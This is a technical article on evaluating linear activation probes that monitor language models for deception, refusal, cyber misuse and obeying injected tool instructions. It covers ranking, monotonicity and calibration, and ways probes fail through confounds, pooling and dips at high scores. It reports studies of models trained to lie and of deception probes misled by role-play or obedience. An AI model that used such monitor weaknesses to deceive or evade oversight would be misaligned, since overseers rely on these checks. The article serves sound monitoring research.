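# When probe scores fail to track behavior in a monotonic, calibrated way

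## What a probe score is and what it is expected to do

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a score from a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations at one layer. Researchers fit probes to detect behaviors that are slow or expensive to judge from the text alone, such as deception, refusal or help with a cyberattack. They expect the score to rise with the behavior, so a response that scores 0.9 should be more likely to be deceptive than one that scores 0.6. This is often true, but a probe that separates deceptive from honest responses well on average can still fail to track deception in one part of its score range, possibly at the top, where a monitor raises alarms.

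Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016, on image-recognition networks. Probes are now used in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strongest of these put a small neural network before the weighted sum, so they are not strictly linear. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue generating. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a system in which a strictly linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute.

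### From activations to a token score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called its activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model used in several probe studies, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each vector. The model already computes these activations to generate text, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that a probe needs about one-millionth of the computation of a second language model reading the same conversation.

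Write $h$ for the activations of one token at one layer. The probe's raw score for that token is

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ shifts the result up or down. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations and $s$ measures how far along it the token lies. To get a number between 0 and 1, builders usually apply the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5 and a raw score of 2 into 0.88. The result looks like a probability. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, call theirs a "probability score", and so do plenty of others. Whether it behaves like one is something to measure.

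The weights come from labelled examples. For their deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used matched pairs. Each pair contained the same true fact, cut off five words before its end, once after a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They gave the probe only the activations from the truncated fact, because the words of the system prompt would have revealed the label.

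There are two common ways to get from such examples to a direction. Logistic regression searches for the $w$ and $b$ that best predict the labels. With $y_i = 1$ for an example that shows the behavior, $y_i = 0$ for one that doesn't, and $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, it minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right].$$

A deceptive example with $p_i = 0.99$ adds about 0.01 to this sum, while one with $p_i = 0.01$, a confident mistake, adds about 4.6. Builders usually also add a penalty on large weights. If the training set has fewer examples than $h$ has entries, some plane will almost always split the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the fit then keeps increasing the weights, which pushes every training score towards 0 or 1. How confident the scores look therefore depends partly on how strong a penalty the builder chose.

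The other method needs no search at all. Average the activations of the examples with the behavior, average those of the examples without it, and subtract:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The difference of class means cancels whatever the two members of a matched pair share. Unlike logistic regression, it ignores how the activations scatter within each class and supplies no $b$. Its raw scores do not center on zero, and the procedure does not tie them to probabilities. When Bajwa and Poesio tested both methods on data unlike the training set, logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best, while the difference of means detected sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) best.

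The builder also has to pick a layer, and typically tries them all. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied whether Llama-3.3-70B distinguishes tests from real use. For each of six datasets, they computed a difference-of-means direction at each of 80 layers and kept the best layer. Their strongest probe used layer 24. Bajwa and Poesio used a 32-layer model and found that the best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations.

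### From token scores to one score

A response of 300 tokens has 300 token scores, and a monitor usually needs one. The simplest rules take the mean of the token scores, their maximum, or the score of the last token. An attention probe learns a second set of weights, $q$, that determines how much each token counts:

$$S = \sum_j a_j \,(v \cdot h_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q \cdot h_k}}.$$

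Here $v$ takes the place of $w$. Because the shares $a_j$ depend on the activations, an attention probe is not strictly linear, though people often discuss it alongside linear probes.

The rule for combining token scores can change a response's score a lot, so a score of 0.9 means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. Suppose a response has ten tokens, and the raw score is 5 for one token in the middle and −2 for the other nine. If the raw scores are combined first and the logistic function is then applied, the mean gives 0.21, the maximum 0.99 and the last token 0.12. An attention probe with the same token scores that gave the middle token half the weight would return 0.82.

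The best rule for combining token scores depends on where the evidence appears in the text. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect high-stakes conversations, where the stakes often depend on the whole exchange. Their attention and mean probes did well, as did a "softmax" probe, which weights tokens by their own scores, while the last-token probe did consistently badly. Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse for sycophancy, because their test replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the one token that carried the information. Averaging also dilutes the signal in long inputs, where a harmful request may take up a few lines out of thousands. One of Kramár and colleagues' remedies was to take maxima instead of weighted averages. But with a maximum, a single odd token can flag a whole response, and a longer response gives more chances for this to happen.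 Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by averaging raw scores over a sliding window of neighboring tokens, so that only a run of high scores counts.

Fitting a probe on one kind of token and reading it on another is also risky. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) estimated directions from the last token of each text, then tested applying them to every token and taking the maximum score. This lowered AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two classes.

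### Ranking, monotonicity and calibration

Someone who reports that a probe "works" could mean that its scores put cases in roughly the right order, that the behavior becomes more common as scores rise across the whole scale, or that the behavior occurs in 90% of cases scored 0.9. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Ranking is the claim that most papers test. An alarm with a threshold $t$ flags every case that scores above $t$. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative cases that it flags. Lowering $t$ can only raise the two rates or leave them where they are. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The same number has a more intuitive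 meaning, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-}).$$

AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC averages over all such pairs, most of which may be easy, and does not depend on a particular threshold. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. Gao reports a more extreme result for a probe designed to detect when an AI agent was about to obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC over single attempts was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none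 of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once.

Monotonicity concerns the observed curve, the rate of the behavior at each level of the score:

$$r(s) = \Pr(\text{behavior} \mid \text{score} = s).$$

The score is monotonic if $r(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that this holds exactly when the ROC curve is concave, meaning it has no dents. The slope of the curve at a given threshold is the likelihood ratio, which is how common that score is among positive cases divided by how common it is among negative ones. The behavior rate rises and falls with this ratio, so if the rate dips at high scores, the ROC curve starts out too shallow and steepens later. AUROC can still be high because it measures only the area under the curve.

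Calibration is the strictest claim about what the number means. A score $p$ is calibrated if, among the cases that receive it, a fraction $p$ show the behavior, so that $r(p) = p$ for every value the probe gives out. (Papers on monitors also say "calibrated" when they mean that someone chose a threshold to hit a target FPR. Alfano and colleagues use the word that way, and it implies nothing about probabilities.)

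A calibrated score must be monotonic. If $p_1 < p_2$ are two scores from a calibrated probe, the behavior rates at those scores are also $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the rate rises with the score. A real dip in the observed curve of behavior rate against score therefore rules out calibration, even without checking whether the probabilities match the rates.

A score can rise steadily with the rate of a behavior without being calibrated. Squaring a perfectly calibrated score keeps the cases in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged and the curve still rises throughout, but cases with a 90% rate now score 0.81 and cases with a 50% rate score 0.25. Even perfect ranking doesn't guarantee calibration. A probe that gives every honest response 0.6 and every deceptive one 0.7 has an AUROC of 1, but both scores are badly wrong as probabilities. A separate recalibration step, fitted on labelled cases, corrects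 this.

Calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. If 29.2% of responses are deceptive, a probe that gives every response a score of 0.292 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of real daily solar-flare forecasts and found that one of the better-calibrated sets was also the worst at distinguishing flare days from quiet ones.

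How much of this a user needs depends on the task. Sorting a queue for human reviewers requires decent ranking. Weighing missed cases against false alarms requires probabilities. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the sensible cutoff is 0.1, but only if a score of 0.1 means a 10% probability. Many monitoring designs implicitly rely on monotonicity. Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system that uses the probe's classification when scores are very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. This saves a lot of money, provided that the highest scores mark the most likely cases.

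### A probe that ranks well and fails at the top

Suppose a probe scores 1,000 responses, and someone sorts them by score into five bins of 200 and checks each response for the behavior. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score bin | With the behavior | Without it | Behavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| 3 | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| 4 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 5 (highest) | 120 | 80 | 60% |
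| All | 292 | 708 | 29.2% |

There are 292 × 708 = 206,736 ways to pair a positive response with a negative one. Responses in the same bin count as tied, and each tie counts as half a pair. Each of the 160 positives in bin 4 scores above the 588 negatives in lower bins and ties with 40, so these positives contribute 160 × (588 + 20) = 97,280 pairs. The 120 positives in bin 5 contribute 120 × (628 + 40) = 80,160, and the twelve positives in bins 2 and 3 add 5,528. The total is 182,968, so AUROC is about 0.885, which many papers would report as a success.

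Yet the top bin is worse than the one below it. Flagging bin 5 catches 120 of the 292 positives, a TPR of 41%, but also flags 80 of the 708 negatives, an FPR of 11.3%. Flagging only bin 4 would catch 55% of the positives at an FPR of 5.6%, but an ordinary threshold can't do this because it would also flag bin 5. In the two-stage design, where the system accepts the top bin's verdict without further review, 80 of the 200 responses in bin 5 would be wrongly flagged.

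The fault lowers AUROC only slightly. If the top two bins were swapped, so that the rates were 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 80%, the curve would be monotonic, but AUROC would rise only from 0.885 to 0.924. The probe would still be poorly calibrated. If the five bins had scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, for example, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a behavior rate of 5%.

How much harm the dip does depends on where the threshold is set. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of 16.9% can flag both top bins and catch 96% of the positives, and the order within those bins makes no difference. The dip harms operators who can tolerate few false alarms, because they have to set the threshold at the very top of the scale.

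A sensible check of a probe starts by plotting the behavior rate against the score and, if the curve bends, finding out why. The next steps are to convert scores to probabilities, choose a threshold, and confirm that the threshold holds on the monitor's real traffic. Testing whether the model uses the direction $w$ to produce the behavior is separate and requires intervening on the activations, by adding the direction at several strengths or removing it.

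## Checking whether the behavior rises with the score

To draw the observed curve, an evaluator needs a set of cases, each with a probe score and an outcome. The height of the curve, and sometimes its shape, depends on which outcome the evaluator records.

### Choosing the outcome

The clearest outcomes to measure are binary, such as whether the agent obeyed the hidden instruction or whether the model refused. The curve should plot the rate of the behavior within each range of scores, which is the average of the zeros and ones in that range.

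Many behaviors leave no such record, so researchers ask a second language model to judge each response on a scale. An average rating of 7 out of 10 for deceptiveness does not mean that 70% of the responses are deceptive. Counting the responses rated at or above a cutoff gives a percentage, but it depends heavily on the judge. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. A rating of 7 or more on the nine-point scale meant acceptable. All 33 set-ups ordered pairs of responses better than chance, but their estimates of the acceptable share ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', but they bunched near the cutoff, and it overstated the acceptable share by 17.3 percentage points.

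Yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem, which is easier to correct. Suppose a judge recognizes a fraction $q_1$ of the true cases and clears a fraction $q_0$ of the others. A true rate $r$ then appears as

$$\hat p = q_1 r + (1-q_0)(1-r).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample with human labels and solving for $r$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, true rates of 80% and 60% appear as 78% and 66%, so a 20-point dip shrinks to 12. If the judge has the same error rates at every score, the curve flattens but keeps its order. If the judge misses more cases at high scores, perhaps because the best-hidden deception scores high, its errors alone can produce a dip. The human-labelled sample should therefore include plenty of high-scoring cases. Asking the judge more than once also helps, because in *Reference-Free Rating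 of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one rating in five differed from the same judge's most frequent rating of that response.

When a probe scores a prompt before the model responds, the natural outcome to compare with the score is how often the behavior occurs over repeated responses to that prompt. A handful of samples gives a poor estimate of this rate. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, calculates that a model with a 50% success rate on a problem has a 31% chance of succeeding in at least three of four attempts, and a 14% chance of succeeding in at least six of eight.

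Testing whether a behavior rises with the probe score requires a behavior that varies across the prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes that separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each of six models. They then sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a judge rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation between probe score and rating stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer of every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's ratings were 0, so there was little variation to correlate with the score. All 1,000 prompts also came from a single benchmark, whereas the AUROC compared that benchmark with user chats, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

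### Drawing the curve

The cases must not have been used to fit the probe, choose its layer or choose the rule for combining token scores. Responses to the same prompt should be on the same side of the split. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which used difference-of-means probes to predict whether a model's attempt at a problem would pass, kept all attempts at each problem in one fold. But it picked the best layer using the same scores it reported, so the reported figure is somewhat optimistic.

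Next, the evaluator sorts the cases by score and divides them into bins with equal numbers of cases. Bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) are often nearly empty in the middle, because the logistic function pushes many scores towards 0 or 1. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, found equal-count bins more robust to systematic bias in a classifier's scores. However, the top equal-count bin may run from 0.70 to 0.999 and hide a dip in how often the behavior occurs above 0.99. An evaluator who cares about that region should plan to split the top bin further.

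People usually choose 10 or 20 bins out of habit. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, derive a number of bins that balances the blur from wide bins against the noise from narrow ones. For plain bin averages, this number grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so doubling it requires about eight times as much data. In small samples, the number of bins can change the whole shape of the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Redrawing the curve with a few more and a few fewer bins is an easy way to check whether a dip is still there.

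Each bin's rate needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, does poorly in small bins and breaks down at rates of 0 or 1, where its width is zero. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

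$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

In the invented five-bin example, none of the 200 responses in the lowest bin showed the behavior. The textbook interval for that bin is 0 to 0, while the Wilson interval is 0 to 1.9%. For the top two bins, the Wilson intervals are 73.9% to 85.0% and 53.1% to 66.5%.

A smooth line through the dots makes the shape easier to see, provided the line can fall as well as rise. *Calibrate* (2022) recommends a flexible model for this and avoids logistic curves, which would impose their own shape. The line should have a confidence band for the whole curve. *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) documents software that produces one, which accompanies *On Binscatter*. If the bins are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten separate 95% intervals misses its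 true rate. A 95% band is wider, so that it covers the entire curve 95% of the time.

### Telling a dip from noise

When one bin falls below the bin before it, start by dividing the drop by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_1 - \hat p_2}{\sqrt{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)/n_1 + \hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)/n_2}}.$$

For the top two bins of the example, 160 of 200 against 120 of 200, $z$ is 0.20/0.045, or about 4.5. Chance almost never produces a drop that large between bins with equal true rates. With a tenth of the data, 16 of 20 against 12 of 20, the percentages are the same but $z$ is about 1.4, and chance would produce such a drop roughly one time in ten. Ten bins have nine adjacent pairs that could show a drop, so the threshold should be higher than for a single planned comparison. Dividing a 5% error rate by nine gives a threshold of about $z = 2.5$.

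This calculation assumes independent cases. Suppose the 200 responses in each bin were ten samples from each of 20 prompts, and the model nearly always behaved the same way on a given prompt. Each bin would then hold about 20 independent cases, and $z$ would drop from 4.5 back to about 1.4. Gao makes the same point about agents, whose repeated attempts at one task are not independent samples. A simple remedy is to resample whole prompts, with all their responses, and recompute the drop each time, though with few prompts even this will understate the uncertainty.

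Adjacent comparisons can also miss a slow decline if each step is too small to stand out. A better test for a slow decline compares two fits to the whole curve, one free to take any shape and one constrained never to fall. *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models* (Chetverikov, 2012) states the null hypothesis as a curve that is non-decreasing everywhere, and the alternative as a curve with a higher rate at $x_1$ than at $x_2$ for some scores $x_1 < x_2$.

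Isotonic regression gives the non-decreasing fit. Wherever a bin falls below its predecessor, the algorithm merges the two and uses their joint rate, and it repeats this until nothing falls. In the five-bin example the fitted rates are 0%, 1%, 5%, 70% and 70%. Twice the difference in log-likelihood measures how much worse this fits than the raw rates $\hat p_j$:

$$G = 2\sum_j \left[k_j \log\frac{\hat p_j}{\tilde p_j} + (n_j-k_j)\log\frac{1-\hat p_j}{1-\tilde p_j}\right],$$

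where bin $j$ has $k_j$ positives among $n_j$ cases and $\tilde p_j$ is its isotonic rate (terms with a count of zero drop out). Only the top two bins contribute, and $G$ is 19.3. To judge its size, simulate new outcomes from the isotonic rates many times, refit both curves and count how often $G$ comes out as large. Here it almost never would. With 20 cases in each of the top bins $G$ is 1.9, and about one simulation in ten would match it. Chetverikov warns that Wang and Meyer, who simulated from an isotonic fit in this way, did not prove that the test keeps its nominal error rate. The common alternative is to simulate from a flat curve, which is more cautious but misses more real dips.

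An isotonic fit on its own can't reveal a dip, because the fitting removes any dip in the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend it for plotting calibration partly because practitioners tend to dismiss falling estimates as artifacts. That is reasonable when there is good reason to expect a rising curve, but here we are checking whether the curve rises.

The two-lines test, which Uri Simonsohn published in *Two Lines* (2018), can check whether the behavior rises and then falls as the score increases. It fits one straight line to the low scores and another to the high scores, and detects a reversal if the slopes have opposite signs and are both statistically significant. To place the breakpoint between the lines, the R version on RDocumentation fits a smooth curve, finds its most extreme interior point, and then moves the breakpoint from there to give the weaker line more data. The lines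 must not be forced to meet, because they would then no longer measure the average slope on each side.

The usual alternative to the two-lines test is to fit a quadratic and look for a significant bend, but this can falsely indicate a reversal when a curve only levels off. Simonsohn (2017) reports in *Two-lines*, a post introducing the test, that quadratics can classify $y = \log x$, which always rises, as a reversal 100% of the time. He also recommends standard errors that allow for uneven noise, after a reader found a case in which the two-lines test gave about 20% false positives without them. Probe data need this correction because a binary outcome is much noisier at a rate of 50% than at 1%. The two-lines test can also miss a dip. If the rates are 10%, 50%, 30%, 60% and 80%, both lines may slope upwards, and only the comparison with an isotonic fit would reveal the fall from 50% to 30%.

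### What a single coefficient hides

Many papers report a correlation instead of a curve. *Refusal Steering* (2025), for instance, reports that the correlation between activations along a direction and a refusal score peaks at 0.835 in layer 42.

In the five-bin example, the correlation between bin number and behavior rate is 0.83, despite the 20-point drop at the top. The rank correlation is 0.90. A straight line fitted to the five rates climbs 19.9 points per bin, and swapping the top two bins to make the curve monotonic would raise that only to 21.9. The two correlations and the slope all describe the overall trend, which is upward. A coefficient of 0.835 is therefore compatible with a dip in the refusal curve, though this example is not evidence that the curve dips.

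### Checking the curve within groups

A curve can also rise for the wrong reason. Suppose the test prompts come from two sources, A and B, and the probe gives each prompt a low or a high score. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Prompts | Rate at low scores | Rate at high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36 of 900 (4%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Group B | 60 of 100 (60%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Pooled | 96 of 1,000 (9.6%) | 452 of 1,000 (45.2%) |

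As the score rises, the pooled rate of the behavior increases from 9.6% to 45.2%, but the rate decreases in each group. The pooled rate increases because most high scores come from group B, where the behavior is common at every score. Pooled AUROC is 0.72, but within each group it is 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The decreases are uncertain ($z$ is 1.3 in group A, 1.9 in group B and 2.3 for the two combined), but neither group provides evidence that the behavior rises with the score.

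*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives the general condition for such a reversal, known as Simpson's paradox. The pooled correlation splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{fg}\;\rho_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-f)(1-g)}\;\rho_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of the variance in score that lies between groups, $g$ is the same share for the behavior, $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the group averages, and $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within groups. The pooled correlation has the opposite sign from the within-group correlation when the two parts have opposite signs and the first is larger in magnitude. In the table, 64% of the variance in score and 28% of the variance in behavior lie between groups. The first part is 0.42 and the second is −0.02, so the pooled correlation is 0.40.

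AUROC splits in the same way. If a fraction $\lambda$ of all positive–negative pairs come from the same group, then, as Bulut writes it,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

When each prompt is its own group, $\lambda$ is tiny. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found that more than 99.93% of the pairs compared different tasks or models. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty, and no information about the run, had an AUROC of 0.9454 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested how well a model's token-level certainty predicts correct answers. One certainty measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but ordered only 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts whether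 a model's answer will be right from the first four tokens of its reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems. These studies predict success and failure, not deception or refusal, but the same arithmetic applies to any behavior.

Pooling data across groups can hide a real correlation or create a spurious one. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested whether statistics of a model's activations indicate question difficulty in several African languages. One statistic had a pooled correlation of 0.296 with the outcome, which shrank to 0.061 after controlling for language. Another went from −0.009 to −0.127, so screening by pooled correlation would have kept the first statistic even though the second had the stronger correlation after the control.

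If the data has a few large groups, such as languages, prompt templates or source datasets, each can have its own curve. If it has many small groups, a single model can fit the bins along with a term for each group. A common shortcut is to subtract the group averages from both the score and the behavior before binning, but Cattaneo and colleagues show that this can distort the curve when score and group are related. An operator whose traffic keeps the same mix of groups can still use one curve pooled across them. But the claim that the probe tracks the behavior rather than the kind of prompt is supported only if the behavior rises with the score within groups.

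### How many cases the top needs

An alarm operates at high scores, where data are scarcest. If an operator can flag only 1% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 cases has only about ten above the threshold. It is more efficient to score a large unlabelled pool and label extra cases from the top. Oversampling high scores does not bias the curve, because the curve gives the rate at each score, as long as cases are selected by score alone. It does change AUROC and the overall rate, so those need reweighting.

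The number of extra labels needed depends on the size of the dip that would matter. If the true rate in the second-highest bin is 80%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 62 independent cases per bin to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% in the top bin. It needs about 230 per bin for a fall to 70% and about 860 for a fall to 75%. Even if every case in the top bin shows the behavior, it takes 59 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that the rate there exceeds 95%, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Gao uses the same inequality to find how many negative cases a false-alarm limit requires.

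These calculations don't hold if someone moves the bin edges until a dip appears or disappears. The evaluator should set the edges from the distribution of scores before anyone looks at the outcomes. If an unexpected dip appears, the best way to test it is with new data. Otherwise, the evaluator can look for dips in one half of the prompts, then use the other half to test any it finds, keeping the edges fixed.

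For each bin, a report of the curve should give the score range, the number of positives and cases, the number of separate prompts they came from, and the uncertainty interval. It should also state how the evaluator set the bin edges, what outcome was measured (with the judge's error rates, if a judge labeled it), which tests for a dip the evaluator ran, and what the curve looked like within groups. McKenzie and colleagues attribute their probes' poor calibration on one medical dataset to small bins, and readers need the counts to assess that explanation.

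Sometimes the data are too limited to show whether behavior rises consistently with the score. *PriorProof* (2026), which measures the novelty of mathematical proofs, checked whether its scores agreed with human raters more often when the gap between two proofs' scores was larger. In four bins of 19 pairs each, ordered from smallest to largest gap, agreement was 63%, 58%, 74% and 84%. The Wilson interval for the second bin ran from 36% to 77%. The paper reports that agreement tended to rise from the first bin to the last, but leaves the order of the middle bins unresolved.

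## Finding out why the curve bends

If a dip remains after the checks for noise, the easiest next step is to read the responses in the top bin. Different faults can bend a curve in the same way, so its shape rarely identifies the cause, but reading the responses often does. They may be innocent responses that share some other property, deceptive ones that a judge mislabelled, or very long ones.

### A confound at the top of the scale

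A confound is a property that correlates with the behavior in the training data but does not produce it. Suppose every deceptive example in a training set is also role-play, and no honest example is. Deception moves the activations in one direction and role-play moves them in another. Both directions predict the labels, so the fitted probe puts weight on both. If deception adds 2 to the score and role-play adds 3, every honest training example scores 0 and every deceptive one scores 5, so the probe looks perfect.

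The test set is less tidy. (These numbers are invented.)

| Responses | Score | Number | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no role-play | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| Deceptive, no role-play | 2 | 200 | 100% |
| Honest role-play | 3 | 50 | 0% |

Each deceptive response outscores 500 of the 550 honest ones, so the AUROC is 500/550, or 0.91. But a threshold between 2 and 3 flags only the 50 role-play responses, for an FPR of 9.1% and a TPR of zero, and a higher threshold flags nothing. A threshold just below 2 catches all 200 deceptive responses at the same FPR. The probe can therefore catch every deceptive response if the operator tolerates an FPR of 10%, but none if the limit is 5%.

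High-scoring negatives that share an identifiable property suggest a confound. The evaluator can test for one by holding that property fixed and redrawing the curve. Without the role-play examples, AUROC is 1. The test set contains no deceptive role-play, so the evaluator has to collect some. If the effects of deception and role-play on the score add, deceptive role-play will score 5, above honest role-play at 3. In that case, the curve rises within each group and bends only when the groups are pooled.

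Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, saw something close to this in Gemma 2 9B. Their baseline deception probe, fitted on true facts each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be honest or deceptive, flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model that had been prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson and encouraged to play down the company's problems. They suspect the probe was reacting to an answer that didn't fit the role.

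von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for confounds more systematically. They had three models answer factual questions, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 personas that reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 responses, which they used to evaluate eight earlier truth and deception probes, all linear. At first the system prompt gave away the label, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt. So they also placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

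A further test set truth against obedience. The model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. These are the AUROCs of four of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B, for ranking true answers above false ones:

| Contrast used to fit the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
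|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe ranks the answers almost perfectly in the wrong order, with obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. But obedience can't be the full explanation, since the probe that did worst on that test did best under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests, yet its AUROC under the shared persona prompt was 0.171, presumably because of some other confound.

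### When truth and compliance coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the limiting case, using a game in which the training labels for the behavior and the confound are identical. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and reverse for a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading the letter.

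On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same. A "truth probe" fitted on those trials is therefore also a "prescribed-answer probe". On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for any such probe

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

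The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples (700 against roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not run a comparison at equal size. The result shows that the bit was still linearly readable, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Sample size seems unlikely to explain a jump from 0.006 to 1.000, though, because extra ally trials would have been just as ambiguous.

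This inversion can occur when the labels are identical, but it doesn't always. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their probes fitted on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

Ordinary validation can't detect the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Refitting a probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while one frozen probe, fitted under a reference wording, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Anyone comparing prompts or checkpoints should therefore report a frozen probe beside the refitted ones. Frozen probes can also fail, however. Mixed probes frozen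 on this game fell as low as 0.282 on a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers.

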